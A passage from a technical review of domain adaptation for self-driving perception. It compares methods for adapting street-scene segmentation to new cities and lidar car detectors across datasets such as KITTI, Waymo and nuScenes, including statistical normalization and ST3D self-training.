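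Chen and colleagues conclude that their method is comparable to training with labels in most cases, but it closed 84 per cent of the gap in Rome and only 38 to 40 per cent in the other three cities. Rome's figure is high mainly because its reference, the score after training with labels, is low. To obtain the reference, the team continued training the network on 90 of a city's 100 labelled images, tested it on the other 10, and repeated this until every image had been tested. In Rome, this training lowered the IoU for buses from 30.4 to 10.6, probably because 90 images contain few buses. Training on thousands of local images would presumably raise the reference scores and make all four shares smaller.

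### Three later methods on the same cities

Tsai and colleagues aligned the output maps instead of the features. A map of predicted labels usually has road at the bottom, sky at the top and buildings on either side, whether the city is Frankfurt or Tokyo. It is also far simpler than the features, because it has only one number per class for each pixel. The discriminator receives the whole map and estimates whether each part comes from Cityscapes or the new city, while the segmentation network learns to make its maps of the new city look like its Cityscapes maps. A second discriminator does the same for a map predicted from an earlier layer. Neither discriminator is needed after training, so the adapted model runs no slower than before.

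With the same network, aligning output maps raised the mIoU by 2.8 points on average, and aligning features raised it by 0.6. Aligning output maps was also less sensitive to the weight of the adversarial loss. In a test that adapted a model from video-game images to Cityscapes, varying the weight over an eightfold range changed the score by 1.3 points with output maps and by 6.5 with features. Lower sensitivity is useful because an engineer without target labels cannot directly find the best weight.

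*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Semantic Segmentation via Class-Balanced Self-Training* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2018) replaced the discriminators with self-training. The model trains on the source labels and its own most confident pseudo-labels, then labels the images again and repeats the cycle. It starts with the most confident 20 per cent of pixels and adds 5 percentage points each round, up to 50 per cent. But confident pixels come mostly from easy classes such as road, so rare classes gradually disappear from the training labels.

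Zou and colleagues rank pixels within each predicted class and use the same share of each class as pseudo-labels. They divide each class's probability by that class's cut-off and choose the class with the highest result, if it exceeds 1. Suppose the cut-off is 0.98 for road and 0.40 for bicycle. A pixel with a probability of 0.55 for road and 0.42 for bicycle then scores 0.56 for road and 1.05 for bicycle, so its pseudo-label is bicycle. Balancing the classes raised the average gain from 3.6 points to 7.6. Self-training later became the main approach for lidar detectors as well.

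In *Road Scenes Segmentation Across Different Domains by Disentangling Latent Representations*, Barbato, Michieli and colleagues (2021) returned to aligning features, but without a discriminator. For each class, they compute a prototype, the average feature vector of Cityscapes cells in that class, and then add three losses. The first pulls features from Cityscapes and the new city towards the prototype of their class. The second pushes the prototypes to be perpendicular to each other. Because no feature value is negative, two classes with perpendicular prototypes cannot rely on the same features. The third pushes feature vectors to have similar lengths in both places. A fourth loss, taken from earlier work, rewards confident predictions in the new city.

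The method first assigns each unlabelled cell to a class by comparing it with the Cityscapes prototypes. It then averages the cells in each class to get prototypes for the new city, and uses those to assign the cells again, ignoring the uncertain ones. The second pass corrects some of the errors that arise because a typical building in Taipei has different features from one in Germany.

| Study | Network | Rome | Rio | Tokyo | Taipei | Average gain |
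|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Dilated FCN | 38.2 → 42.9 | 38.5 → 42.5 | 39.2 → 42.8 | 35.1 → 39.6 | 4.2 |
| Tsai and colleagues | ResNet-101 | 50.9 → 53.8 | 48.2 → 51.6 | 47.7 → 49.9 | 46.5 → 49.1 | 2.8 |
| Zou and colleagues | ResNet-38 | 45.7 → 53.6 | 45.4 → 52.2 | 40.3 → 48.8 | 43.2 → 50.3 | 7.6 |
| Barbato and colleagues | ResNet-101 | 51.0 → 56.2 | 48.9 → 52.3 | 47.8 → 50.0 | 46.3 → 50.0 | 3.6 |

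Replacing the network helped more than any of the adaptation methods. Without adaptation, the ResNet-101 of Tsai and colleagues scored 8.5 to 12.7 points higher than the network of Chen and colleagues. In Rome, it scored 7 points higher than a version of the older network trained on that city.

Zou and colleagues' large gain is also due in part to their unadapted network, which labelled the sky poorly, with an IoU of 46.6 in Tokyo against 89.2 for Tsai and colleagues' network. Better sky labelling accounts for about 2.4 of the 8.5 points gained in Tokyo, and the two methods' final scores are within 1.2 points of each other in every city. The table in Zou and colleagues' paper mistakenly lists Chen and colleagues' adapted scores, 42.8 for Tokyo and 39.6 for Taipei, as Tsai and colleagues' unadapted scores. This error makes the gain from aligning output maps look about three times as large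 as it was.

### Why the gains were small and the best method changed

Four years of work on adaptation brought the best scores to between 50 and 56 per cent. The gains were small partly because the unadapted models already labelled the large classes well. With ResNet-101, roads, buildings, vegetation and sky mostly had IoUs between 75 and 93, so the room for improvement was in riders, signs, traffic lights and two-wheelers. A model's pseudo-labels are least reliable for these classes. Matching features cannot compensate for unreliable pseudo-labels, and the error bound from learning theory implies that it can make a model worse when class frequencies differ between cities.

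The same methods gained more on larger shifts. Tsai and colleagues gained 8.1 points adapting from the computer-generated SYNTHIA images to Cityscapes, using the same 13 classes. Computer graphics differ from photographs in texture and light throughout the image, and a discriminator can detect and reduce that kind of difference. Between real cities, more of the remaining error may come from particular objects the model has rarely seen.

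Among the methods Barbato and colleagues compared, theirs scored best in three cities, but another method beat it in Rio, and the runner-up changed from city to city. They take this as a sign that many methods are unstable on the benchmark. Zou and colleagues' method, which they did not include, scored higher in Taipei than any method they compared.

Some of these changes reflect real differences in what the cities contain. A method that labels two-wheelers well can bring larger gains in a city full of scooters. Barbato and colleagues' method raised the IoU for motorcycles by 10.8 points in Taipei, and for riders by 14.4 points in Rio and 15.8 in Rome. But it lowered the IoU for buses in all four cities, from 40.0 to 23.0 in Rio.

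Much of the rest is probably noise. Each city has only 100 test images, and the 13 classes count equally towards the average, so how a model labels a few buses can change the ranking. In Rio, the winning rival led by 0.4 points, and its better score on buses alone raised its average by 0.5. Models of the same design also vary from one training run to the next. Tsai and colleagues and Barbato and colleagues list almost equal Tokyo scores for the unadapted ResNet-101, 47.7 and 47.8, but the IoU for buses is 7.7 in one and 18.2 in the other. The 0.1-point lead in Tokyo is therefore no evidence that one method is better there.

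### Large pretrained vision models

Since then, the networks have changed more than the adaptation methods. DINOv2, for example, is a vision foundation model pretrained on unlabelled images. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (2024) describes how engineers turn it into a segmenter by attaching a decoder that predicts classes, then training the whole model on labelled street scenes.

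Unadapted accuracy was much higher with DINOv2 pretraining. When trained only on images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, the ResNet-101 of Tsai and colleagues had an mIoU of 36.6 on Cityscapes, and adaptation raised it to 42.4. Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025), in *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?*, started from DINOv2 and reached 71.8 on the same task without adaptation. The decoder and training recipe also changed, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

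Englert and colleagues then tested whether adaptation still improves such a model. They used *VFM-UDA++*, a method that Englert and Dubbelman (2025) designed for pretrained models. A teacher network, whose weights are a running average of the student's, produces pseudo-labels for the target images. The student trains on these and the source labels, with more weight on the pseudo-labels when the teacher is confident about more of the image. The student must also predict the same labels when parts of the image are hidden. A further loss keeps the student's features close to those of the pretrained model, to preserve what it learned in pretraining.

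Their tests with real images come closest to a change of city. The source was BDD, a collection of American street scenes, and the target was Cityscapes, a German one, so the camera changed as well as the country. The model scored 77.7 per cent without adaptation and 80.3 with it. A model trained on all the Cityscapes labels scored 85.0, so adaptation closed 36 per cent of the gap. Eight years earlier, Chen and colleagues had closed 38 to 40 per cent of the gap in Rio, Tokyo and Taipei, and 84 per cent in Rome, where the reference was weak.

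Adaptation no longer helped when the team added two more labelled datasets, Mapillary Vistas and ACDC, to the source. *TMT* (2025) describes Mapillary Vistas as drawn from around the world, and ACDC shows streets in bad weather and at night. The extra labels raised the unadapted score by 5.3 points to 83.0, twice the gain that adaptation to the target had given. Adaptation then lowered the score slightly, to 82.7. However, the worldwide images may include streets much like those in Cityscapes, so this is a weaker test of an unseen place than training on BDD alone.

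Englert and colleagues conclude that adaptation is not key to autonomous driving, because simpler training on varied source data gives nearly the same result. They concede that this assumes the source data covers everywhere the car will drive, which a company may be unable to guarantee, so they would keep adaptation as a fallback. One of their experiments supports that use, because adapting to the target protected the model against a poor choice of training data. Replacing one computer-generated dataset in the source with another lowered the unadapted model's score by 3.8 points and the adapted model's by only 0.7.

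Labels from the target dataset still helped a little. Starting from a model trained on the three real source datasets, the team continued training with 186 labelled Cityscapes images, a sixteenth of the full set. Plain training reached 83.5 per cent. Combining the labels with adaptation on unlabelled images reached 84.7, the same as plain training with all the labels. At 90 minutes per image, 186 images take about 280 hours to label, which is feasible for one city but a large total across many. In the tests with computer-generated source data, adding the extra Cityscapes images to the unlabelled target set lowered the score by 0.3 points with one source dataset and did not change it with three.

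Research on adaptation continues, mainly for models trained on computer-generated images. *Dual-Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) addresses two weaknesses that also affect the methods of 2018 and 2021. Confident pseudo-labels cover only part of each image, and prototypes computed by a model trained on the source data inherit that model's bias. Its method uses two pretrained models, SAM to extend learning to more of the pixels and DINOv3 to build steadier prototypes.

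### Classes that pretraining has not solved

A high mean IoU can hide poor performance on individual classes. Englert and colleagues' unadapted model with three source datasets scored 1.7 points below the one trained with all the target labels. Over 19 classes, that gap totals 32 points of IoU, which could all come from two rare classes. Their target dataset is also German, so the result is little evidence of how well a model would label scooters in Taipei, and none of their tests uses the four Cross-City cities.

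Results suggest that models pretrained on images together with text are likely to label riders and trains poorly. *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2026) lists scores for six existing models of this kind, trained on Cityscapes and tested on ACDC. Their IoU was between 74 and 86 for roads, but between 0.1 and 14.5 for riders and between 9.0 and 12.1 for trains. The test was harder than a change of city alone, because the weather and light also changed and the models appear to have had labels for only seven of the 19 classes, which did not include riders or trains. The low scores therefore show that pretraining supplied very little for these two classes when labels were missing.

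Riders were also a weak class in Taipei in 2017 and again in 2021, when the best-adapted ResNet-101 reached an IoU of only 12.5. A rider looks much like a pedestrian except for the vehicle underneath, and the distinction matters because scooters move much faster than pedestrians. In a city with many scooters, labelling a few hundred local images is safer than relying on pretraining alone, at least until someone tests the newer models there on each class.

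## Lidar detectors moved from Germany to the United States, 2019 to 2020

A 3D detector can find a car and still return a box of the wrong size. Wang and colleagues concluded in 2020 that wrong-sized boxes explain most of the accuracy lidar detectors lose when moved between Germany and the United States, and that the size errors occur because cars in the two countries differ in size. Their evidence is strong for moves to and from KITTI, the German dataset, but much weaker for moves between the other datasets.

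The team trained two detectors on each of five datasets (KITTI, Argoverse 1, nuScenes, Waymo's data and Lyft's recordings from Palo Alto) and tested every model on all five. PointRCNN works directly on the lidar points, proposing boxes around those that probably belong to a car, and a second network refines the boxes. PIXOR converts the points into a grid seen from above, and the team scored it only in bird's-eye view.

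The table shows PointRCNN's 3D AP at an IoU threshold of 0.7 for cars of moderate difficulty, which are those within 70 metres and at most partly hidden by other objects. Bold figures are reference results from models trained on the target dataset.

| Trained on | Tested on KITTI | Argoverse | nuScenes | Lyft | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | **68.9** | 22.3 | 8.3 | 33.7 | 12.3 |
| Argoverse | 31.4 | **44.2** | 11.8 | 42.1 | 35.1 |
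| nuScenes | 10.7 | 17.1 | **21.2** | 25.0 | 30.8 |
| Lyft | 34.3 | 35.3 | 12.3 | **65.5** | 53.2 |
| Waymo | 13.2 | 29.8 | 13.7 | 53.8 | **67.9** |

On every dataset, the detector trained on that dataset scored highest. On Waymo's data, the KITTI-trained detector scored 12.3, 82 per cent below the Waymo-trained detector's 67.9. (The paper's text gives 11.9 and 85.3 for this comparison, but its tables show that those are the scores for easy cars.) The drop was similar in the other direction. On KITTI, the Waymo-trained detector scored 13.2 and the KITTI-trained one 68.9. PIXOR also transferred poorly between the two datasets. Its bird's-eye AP on Waymo's data was 23.4 after training on KITTI and 76.4 after training on Waymo's data.

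### Cars found but boxed wrongly

With a strict IoU limit, a car the detector overlooked and a car it boxed badly both count as misses. To tell them apart, Wang and colleagues tested the PointRCNN models on KITTI and gradually lowered the limit. AP rose immediately and levelled off once the limit was below 0.4, where the models trained elsewhere did about as well as the one trained on KITTI. The models trained elsewhere had therefore found the cars but boxed them badly.

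The team then corrected only the sizes of the predicted boxes. If a box overlapped a real car with an IoU above 0.2, they gave it that car's true length, width and height, but left its heading and the centre of its base unchanged. This raised the KITTI-trained detector's score on Waymo's data from 12.3 to 63.0, closing 91 per cent of the gap with the detector trained on Waymo's data. The same correction raised that detector's score from 67.9 to 74.4, leaving a gap of 11 points, compared with 56 before.

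The scores at different distances also suggest that car size was the main problem. For cars within 30 metres, the KITTI-trained detector scored 14.0 on Waymo's data and the reference scored 87.2. Between 30 and 50 metres, the scores were 21.4 and 68.8. Nearby cars return the most lidar points, so the loss should have been smallest for them if sparse data had been the main problem.

### How a perfectly centred box fails

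The average car is 3.89 metres long, 1.62 wide and 1.53 high in KITTI, and 4.80 by 2.11 by 1.79 metres in Waymo's data. If a detector places a box of KITTI's average size on Waymo's average car, with the centre and heading exactly right, the box lies entirely inside the true one. Their volumes are 9.64 and 18.13 cubic metres, so the IoU is 9.64/18.13, or 0.53. The car therefore counts as found at an IoU threshold of 0.5 but as missed at 0.7.

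The predicted box has 81 per cent of the true length, 77 per cent of the true width and 85 per cent of the true height. No single error would bring the IoU below 0.7, but any two together would. In bird's-eye view, which ignores height, the IoU is 0.62, much closer to the limit than in 3D. This may be why the KITTI-trained detector did better on Waymo's data in that view, with an AP of 43.9 against a reference of 85.9. The same calculation in 3D gives an IoU of 0.65 for Argoverse's average car, 0.62 for Lyft's and 0.61 for nuScenes's.

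A lidar measures only the sides of a car that face it, so a detector has to estimate the car's full size from the cars in its training data. Germany's best-selling car was the Volkswagen Golf, about 4 metres long, while the American best-seller was the Ford F-Series pick-up, at about 5 metres. When Wang and colleagues tested the Waymo-trained detector on KITTI, most of its boxes were close to the sizes of cars in the Waymo data, although the cars in KITTI were smaller.

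According to *CornerPoint3D* (2025), detectors guess the centre of the car in the same way, because no lidar points surround it. If a box starts correctly at the rear bumper but is 91 centimetres too short, its centre is about 45 centimetres too close to the rear. Restoring the true length around that centre makes the box overhang the rear bumper, which limits the IoU to 0.83 even if everything else is right. The experiment with true sizes may therefore understate how much wrong assumptions about car size harm detection.

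Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Cross-Domain Problem for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, repeated the cross-dataset tests with three other detectors, one of them a transformer. Trained on Waymo's data and tested on KITTI, the detectors scored between 17.3 and 26.9, while the references scored between 59.6 and 70.5. The team also measured the error in each dimension separately. Length and width errors were about equal in metres, so width errors reduced the overlap more. An error of 30 centimetres is 6 per cent of the length of Waymo's average car but 14 per cent of its width.

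IoU also doesn't measure where the error is. *Detect Closer Surfaces that can be Seen* (2024) points out that two predicted boxes can overlap a car equally even if one fits the near side well and the other fits the far side. To brake behind that car, a vehicle needs an accurate position for the near side, so some boxes that fail at 0.7 IoU could still be good enough for braking.

### Statistical normalization

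Wang and colleagues' remedy, statistical normalization, resizes the cars in the source data to match the target's average. From KITTI to Waymo, it works as follows:

1. Subtract KITTI's average car size from Waymo's. The differences are 0.91 metres in length, 0.49 in width and 0.26 in height.
2. Add these differences to the box of every labelled car in KITTI. A car 4.00 metres long becomes 4.91 metres long.
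3. Stretch the lidar points inside the old box to fill the new one. A point 1.00 metre ahead of the car's centre moves to 1.23 metres ahead.
4. Paste the stretched cars back into their scenes and continue training the detector on them.

The method needs three averages from the target area and no recordings. It adds the same amount to every car's size, so it corrects the average size but not how much sizes vary.

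The team compared it with two alternatives. Output correction adds the same three differences to the detector's finished boxes, without further training. Fine-tuning continues training on 10 labelled scenes from the target dataset, each a single point cloud, and the reported score is an average over five rounds. The table shows the 3D AP for moderate-difficulty cars after moving from KITTI, with the share of the gap closed in brackets.

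| Target | Unadapted | Output correction | Statistical normalization | 10 labelled scenes | Target-trained reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 12.3 | 13.1 (1%) | 49.4 (67%) | 55.3 (77%) | 67.9 |
| Lyft | 33.7 | 17.8 (−50%) | 53.1 (61%) | 53.4 (62%) | 65.5 |
| Argoverse | 22.3 | 7.9 (−66%) | 38.2 (73%) | 37.3 (68%) | 44.2 |
| nuScenes | 8.3 | 6.8 (−12%) | 16.4 (63%) | 12.5 (33%) | 21.2 |

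Statistical normalization closed between 61 and 73 per cent of the gap on all four targets. Output correction mostly made the detector worse. Wang and colleagues explain that the detector already enlarges its boxes a little when it sees larger cars, so adding the full size difference makes them too large. Most of the error seems to be vertical, since output correction on Waymo's data raised the bird's-eye AP from 43.9 to 69.1, closing 60 per cent of that gap, but barely changed the 3D score.

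These results depend on having the right averages, which the team took from the target datasets' own labels. A company entering a new city would not have those labels, so the team also tried estimating the averages from car sales figures in Germany and the United States. The score on Waymo's data then rose only to 22.9, which closes 19 per cent of the gap. The method closed 31 per cent of the gap on Argoverse, 36 per cent on nuScenes and 44 per cent on Lyft. Wang and colleagues call these results slightly worse than those with the datasets' averages, but on Waymo's data the method lost most of its benefit.

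The problem there is probably width. According to the sales figures, American cars are 14 centimetres wider than German ones, but Waymo's boxes are 49 centimetres wider than KITTI's. Some of that difference may come from Waymo's labelling rules, which put vehicles of every kind in one class, and not from the cars on the road. Later methods resize the training cars at random, so they don't need averages.

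For a company with no labels, labelling 10 local scenes may be the more dependable choice. It takes little work and exposes the detector to the local sensor and labelling rules. Detectors trained on Lyft and Waymo data, then fine-tuned on 20 labelled KITTI scenes, matched one trained from scratch on 500.

### Whether size is the main cause

Normalization closed almost the same share of the gap on Waymo's data and on nuScenes. It gained 37 points on Waymo's data and only 8 on nuScenes, but the whole gap on nuScenes was only 13 points. The smaller gain therefore doesn't seem to count against the size explanation. The nuScenes gap was small because even the detector trained on nuScenes did poorly. Between 30 and 50 metres, it scored 4.1 and the KITTI-trained detector scored 4.5. The nuScenes lidar has 32 beams to KITTI's 64, and this sparseness probably limited both detectors.

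Moves between the other four datasets are harder to explain by car size. The average car in each is between 4.5 and 4.8 metres long, and normalization lowered the score in 8 of the 12 moves. The only substantial gain was 8.5 points, from Argoverse to Waymo, the two datasets that differ most in car size among the four. Large gaps remained elsewhere. The detector trained on nuScenes scored 25.0 on Lyft's data, while the reference scored 65.5, although the average cars in the two datasets differ by no more than 9 centimetres in any dimension. Normalization lowered the detector's score to 24.5.

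As with easy cars, the loss is much smaller in bird's-eye view (71.4 against 83.7), so most of the 3D loss must come from errors in the height or vertical position of the boxes. Giving each box its car's true size raised the 3D score to 45.1. So the detector got the sizes of individual cars wrong even though the average sizes matched, and it also put many boxes in the wrong place.

Results on KITTI suggest that the training sensor also matters. Normalization closed 68 per cent of the gap for the detector trained on Lyft and 61 per cent for the one trained on Waymo, but only 35 per cent for nuScenes and 24 per cent for Argoverse. The nuScenes and Argoverse lidar data are sparser. nuScenes has 32 beams, and the beams of Argoverse's two stacked lidars lie so close together in pairs that they add little detail. For the nuScenes detector, 10 labelled KITTI scenes closed 60 per cent of the gap,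 presumably because they also provided examples of how cars appear in 64-beam lidar data.

The number of points also affected PIXOR. When the team resampled every point cloud to a fixed number of points, as PointRCNN does, the Waymo-trained PIXOR's bird's-eye AP on KITTI rose from 10.0 to 23.8, but the KITTI-trained PIXOR's AP on Waymo fell from 23.4 to 14.8.

Differences in car size are therefore a good explanation for most of the drop in 3D accuracy between KITTI and the other datasets at an IoU threshold of 0.7. They do not explain why a detector trained in one American city would fail in another where the cars are about the same size.

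### San Francisco against Phoenix and Mountain View

Waymo's *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* had already compared two American areas, San Francisco and a suburban area combining Phoenix and Mountain View, using the same sensors and labelling rules in both. Waymo's engineers trained PointPillars, a detector that divides the point cloud into vertical columns, on each area and tested each trained version in both. They scored it with APH, which is AP with each correct detection weighted by how accurately the detector predicts the object's heading.

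| Tested on | Trained in the same area | Trained in the other area | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, suburban | 44.0 | 36.7 | 7.3 |
| Vehicles, San Francisco | 49.2 | 42.5 | 6.7 |
| Pedestrians, suburban | 20.6 | 19.9 | 0.7 |
| Pedestrians, San Francisco | 47.6 | 29.7 | 17.9 |

The vehicle losses are 17 and 14 per cent of the reference scores. The paper's text gives losses of 8.0 and 7.6 points, which do not match its table. The comparison with the 82 per cent loss between KITTI and Waymo is rough because the detectors and metrics differ, but it suggests that changing the area alone lowers scores much less than changing the country, lidar and labels together.

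A shortage of training data is also unlikely to explain the drop in vehicle detection performance in the suburbs. The San Francisco training set has 2.9 million labelled vehicles and the suburban set has 1.9 million, yet the detector trained in San Francisco did worse in the suburbs than the one trained there. The paper does not investigate whether differences in streets, traffic or vehicles caused the drop.

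The amount of training data matters more for pedestrians. The suburban training set has 210,000 labelled pedestrians and San Francisco's has 2 million, and the paper suggests this difference may explain the large loss in San Francisco. It could also explain why the suburban loss looks small. A detector trained on both areas scored 25.7 for suburban pedestrians, 5 points above the reference, so the reference score was probably low because the suburban training set had too few pedestrians.

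### Changing the sensor but not the place

The opposite experiment keeps the streets the same and changes the lidar. Two datasets usually differ in both, because they come from different places and, as *3DLabelProp* (2025) notes, every pair differs in sensors. Richter, Faion and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Domain Gap in LiDAR Object Detection Networks*, avoided this by mounting two types of lidar on one car, one high-resolution and one low-resolution. They recorded with both at once on a 7,800-kilometre drive through 33 European cities, then trained and tested a detector based on PIXOR on each sensor's data.

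Training a detector on the sensor used for testing, rather than the other sensor, raised its AP by 6 to 7 per cent. The test sensor mattered more. Testing on high-resolution data instead of low-resolution data raised AP by 25 per cent for the detector trained on high resolution and 11 per cent for the one trained on low resolution. A sparse lidar thus makes detection harder whichever sensor the model was trained on, which would explain why Wang and colleagues' detector trained on nuScenes scored higher on Waymo's data (30.8) than on nuScenes (21.2).

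Detectors lose more accuracy when the difference in lidar resolution is larger. In *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors*, Eskandar, Zhang and colleagues (2024) removed beams from KITTI's recordings, which left the streets, cars and labels unchanged. PV-RCNN, a detector that combines points with grid cells, scored 77.6 for cars with half the beams and 54.1 with a quarter when trained on the full recordings. Versions trained on the reduced data scored 81.5 and 72.7, about 4 and 19 points higher.

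Eskandar and colleagues recovered nearly all of this by randomly removing beams during training, which imitated the test exactly and raised the scores to 82.7 and 71.6. The same technique helped less from Waymo to nuScenes, where the vertical field of view and the location also change. It raised the score from 20.4 to 24.0, closing 21 per cent of the gap to the reference score of 37.9.

They also tested the size explanation without retraining. Many detectors start from an anchor, a template box close to the average size of the training cars, and predict how each real car differs from it. Changing only the anchor raised the score of the detector SECOND from 16.4 to 66.8 when it was trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI. Waymo and nuScenes have similar average car sizes, and the same change raised the score on nuScenes only from 18.7 to 21.3.

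The contrast supports Wang and colleagues' explanation for Germany but suggests that it has limits elsewhere. However, Eskandar and colleagues chose the anchors using labels from the target dataset, so a company without those labels might not reach the same scores. The best anchor was always smaller than the one used in training, even when the target dataset's cars were larger on average, so changing the anchor must correct something besides the difference in average car size.

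Moving detectors from Waymo to nuScenes has remained difficult. Those compared in *DALI* (2024), a study of adaptation with pseudo-labels, averaged a 3D AP of only about 20, which the study attributes to nuScenes' sparse and less accurate point clouds. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025) points out that vehicles with different sensor layouts produce different point clouds even within one region, so a company that changes its lidar can also lose accuracy in a city where it already drives.

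## Adapting lidar detectors with their own predictions, from 2021

In self-training, a model learns from its own predictions, called pseudo-labels. This requires only unlabelled recordings, whereas statistical normalization requires the average size of local cars. Zou and colleagues used self-training for street images in 2018. *ST3D* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2021) introduced the lidar version that later studies use as a baseline.

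Boxes are harder to filter than pixel labels. A pixel's class is either right or wrong, but a box can surround a real car and still have the wrong length, position or heading. A detector's confidence that an object is a car is a poor measure of how well the box fits, so filtering by confidence keeps many boxes that fit badly.

### The training cycle

ST3D works as follows, where an epoch is one pass through the training recordings:

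1. Train the detector on the labelled source data, stretching or shrinking each car at random.
2. Run the detector on every target recording and remove duplicate boxes.
3. Sort the boxes by a quality score between 0 and 1. A score of at least 0.6 makes a box a pseudo-label. A score from 0.25 up to 0.6 makes it an ignored region. Discard the rest.
4. Compare the new boxes with those stored in earlier rounds. If an old box and a new one have an IoU of at least 0.1, keep the one with the higher score.
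5. Store new boxes that match nothing. Keep an old box after one round without a match, turn it into an ignored region after two in a row, and delete it after three.
6. Train on the target recordings for two epochs, with the stored boxes as labels.
7. Go back to step 2, and stop after 30 epochs.

The random scaling in step 1 keeps the detector from learning one typical car size. To adapt a detector from Waymo's data to KITTI, Yang and colleagues multiplied each car's length, width and height by separate random factors between 0.75 and 1.1, and moved the lidar points inside the box to match. A car of Waymo's average length, 4.80 metres, could become 3.60 to 5.28 metres long, a range that includes KITTI's average of 3.89 metres.

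A small addition to the network produces the quality score by predicting the IoU between each box and the true one. Doubtful boxes become ignored regions, where training treats the points as neither car nor background, so a wrong guess does no harm. Step 4 keeps one of the two boxes instead of averaging them, because the average of two boxes with very different headings can point in a direction that neither box did.

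Most pseudo-labels mark cars that the detector already detects well, so training on them soon stops improving the detector. ST3D therefore randomly rotates and rescales the scenes and the cars, and widens the range of these changes by a factor of 1.2 every five epochs. By the last stage, the range is about 2.5 times as wide as at the start.

In an invented example, a hatchback 3.9 metres long is parked in Karlsruhe. In the first round, the detector trained on Waymo's data returns a box 4.5 metres long with a score of 0.52, and the car becomes an ignored region. The detector then trains for two epochs on other cars that the lidar scanned more clearly. In the second round, it returns a box 4.1 metres long with a score of 0.66. The new box overlaps the old one and has a higher score, so it replaces the old one and the hatchback becomes a training example. If the detector had missed the car in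 the second round, the ignored region would have stayed in the memory with one miss recorded.

All of this happens on stored recordings before the vehicle goes into service, unlike test-time adaptation.

### Large gains on KITTI, small ones elsewhere

The table gives the 3D AP for cars at an IoU threshold of 0.7. The detector is SECOND with the added quality score, except in the last column, which gives the share for PV-RCNN.

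| Move | Unadapted | ST3D | Target-trained reference | Share of the gap closed | Share with PV-RCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo to KITTI | 27.5 | 61.8 | 73.5 | 75% | 71% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 17.9 | 54.1 | 73.5 | 65% | 74% |
| Waymo to Lyft | 54.3 | 59.2 | 68.8 | 34% | 15% |
| Waymo to nuScenes | 17.2 | 20.2 | 34.9 | 17% | 9% |

(The paper prints 59.5 per cent for nuScenes to KITTI, but its own scores give 65.)

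Yang and colleagues tested ST3D on five more dataset pairs without changing any settings. From Lyft to KITTI, it closed 75 per cent of the gap. On the other four pairs, which had Waymo, Lyft or nuScenes as the target, it closed between 13 and 35 per cent. Across all nine pairs, ST3D closed most of the gap when the target was KITTI and about a third or less for the other targets.

Car size explains much of this difference. KITTI's cars are smaller, and at a looser IoU threshold of 0.5 the Waymo-trained detector needed no adapting, scoring 89.9 before adaptation and 89.5 after, against a reference of 92.3. So ST3D had corrected the boxes of cars that the detector was already finding. On nuScenes, the detector scored only 37.6 before adaptation and 39.0 after at the looser threshold, against a reference of 58.9. It was missing cars or placing them badly, and self-training did little to fix this.

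According to Yang and colleagues, adapting a detector to a sparser lidar is harder than adapting it to a denser one. A scene in Waymo's data has about 160,000 points and one in nuScenes about 25,000. A detector trained on dense data assigns low confidence scores where points are sparse, so it produces too few good pseudo-labels to learn from.

Some of the remaining gap on Lyft's data probably comes from its labelling rules. Lyft's annotators left many vehicles beside the road unlabelled, so a detector trained on Waymo's data is penalised for finding them. The detector cannot learn this rule from unlabelled recordings.

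The 75 per cent figure for Waymo to KITTI also depends on a modest reference score. The same detector trained on KITTI reached 81.9 with a finer grid and an augmentation that pastes labelled cars into other scenes, and ST3D closed 63 per cent of the gap to that score. This comparison is somewhat unfair to ST3D, which ran without either improvement to save memory and computing time.

### What each step contributed

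Random scaling produced most of the improvement when a detector trained on Waymo was adapted to KITTI. On its own, it raised the score from 27.5 to 54.7, closing 59 per cent of the gap before the detector was trained on any of KITTI's German recordings. Self-training then added about 7 points. Without random scaling, self-training raised the score to only 34.8.

Yang and colleagues tested the other steps by replacing random scaling with statistical normalization, which uses KITTI's true average object sizes, and adding one component at a time.

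| Components | 3D AP |
|---|---|
| Statistical normalization only | 59.2 |
| + plain self-training | 65.9 |
| + ignored regions | 67.4 |
| + predicted IoU as the quality score | 70.6 |
| + memory across rounds | 72.5 |
| + augmentation that grows harder | 73.4 |

The final score matches the reference, but a company can use this method only if it knows the local car sizes. Plain self-training accounts for nearly half of the 14-point gain, and the better quality score is the most useful refinement. Removing augmentation altogether lowered the score by 6.6 points, while starting it at full strength instead of building up gradually lowered it by about one point.

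### How wrong pseudo-labels reinforce themselves

Suppose a detector mistakes a slim tree for a pedestrian and gives the box a score of 0.62. The box becomes a pseudo-label, and training on it raises the scores of similar trees, so more of them pass the 0.6 threshold in the next round. A pedestrian the detector misses gets no pseudo-label and counts as background, so training lowers the scores of similar pedestrians.

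The memory removes boxes that appear in some rounds but not others, but it cannot remove an error that the detector makes every time. If every box is 20 centimetres too long, the old and new boxes match. The quality score does not expose the error either, because during self-training the network learns to predict the overlap with pseudo-labels that are also 20 centimetres too long. This is probably why self-training achieved so little without random scaling, which corrects the sizes before the first round.

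The same team addressed these errors in *ST3D++* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2021), which also extended the method to pedestrians and cyclists. They found that predicted overlap was a poor filter for pedestrians. Of the pedestrian boxes with a predicted overlap between 0.7 and 0.8, 67 per cent were correct, compared with 90 per cent of those with a class confidence in the same range. For cars, predicted overlap was the better filter, with 87 per cent correct against 80 per cent for class confidence. Class confidence works better for pedestrians because they are easily confused with poles or trees. Predicted overlap works better for cars because they are easy to tell from the background but hard to measure.

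ST3D++ therefore uses a weighted average of the two:

score = φ × class confidence + (1 − φ) × predicted overlap

If φ is 0.5, a pole with a predicted overlap of 0.7 and a class confidence of 0.3 scores 0.5. It becomes an ignored region, whereas ST3D would have made it a pseudo-label. In the ablation, the combined score raised pedestrian AP by 4.2 points and left car AP unchanged.

ST3D++ also brings the labelled source scenes back into training. Each step combines them with pseudo-labelled target scenes, so the correct source labels offset some of the wrong pseudo-labels. The source scenes contain poles and trees that the detector must not classify as pedestrians.

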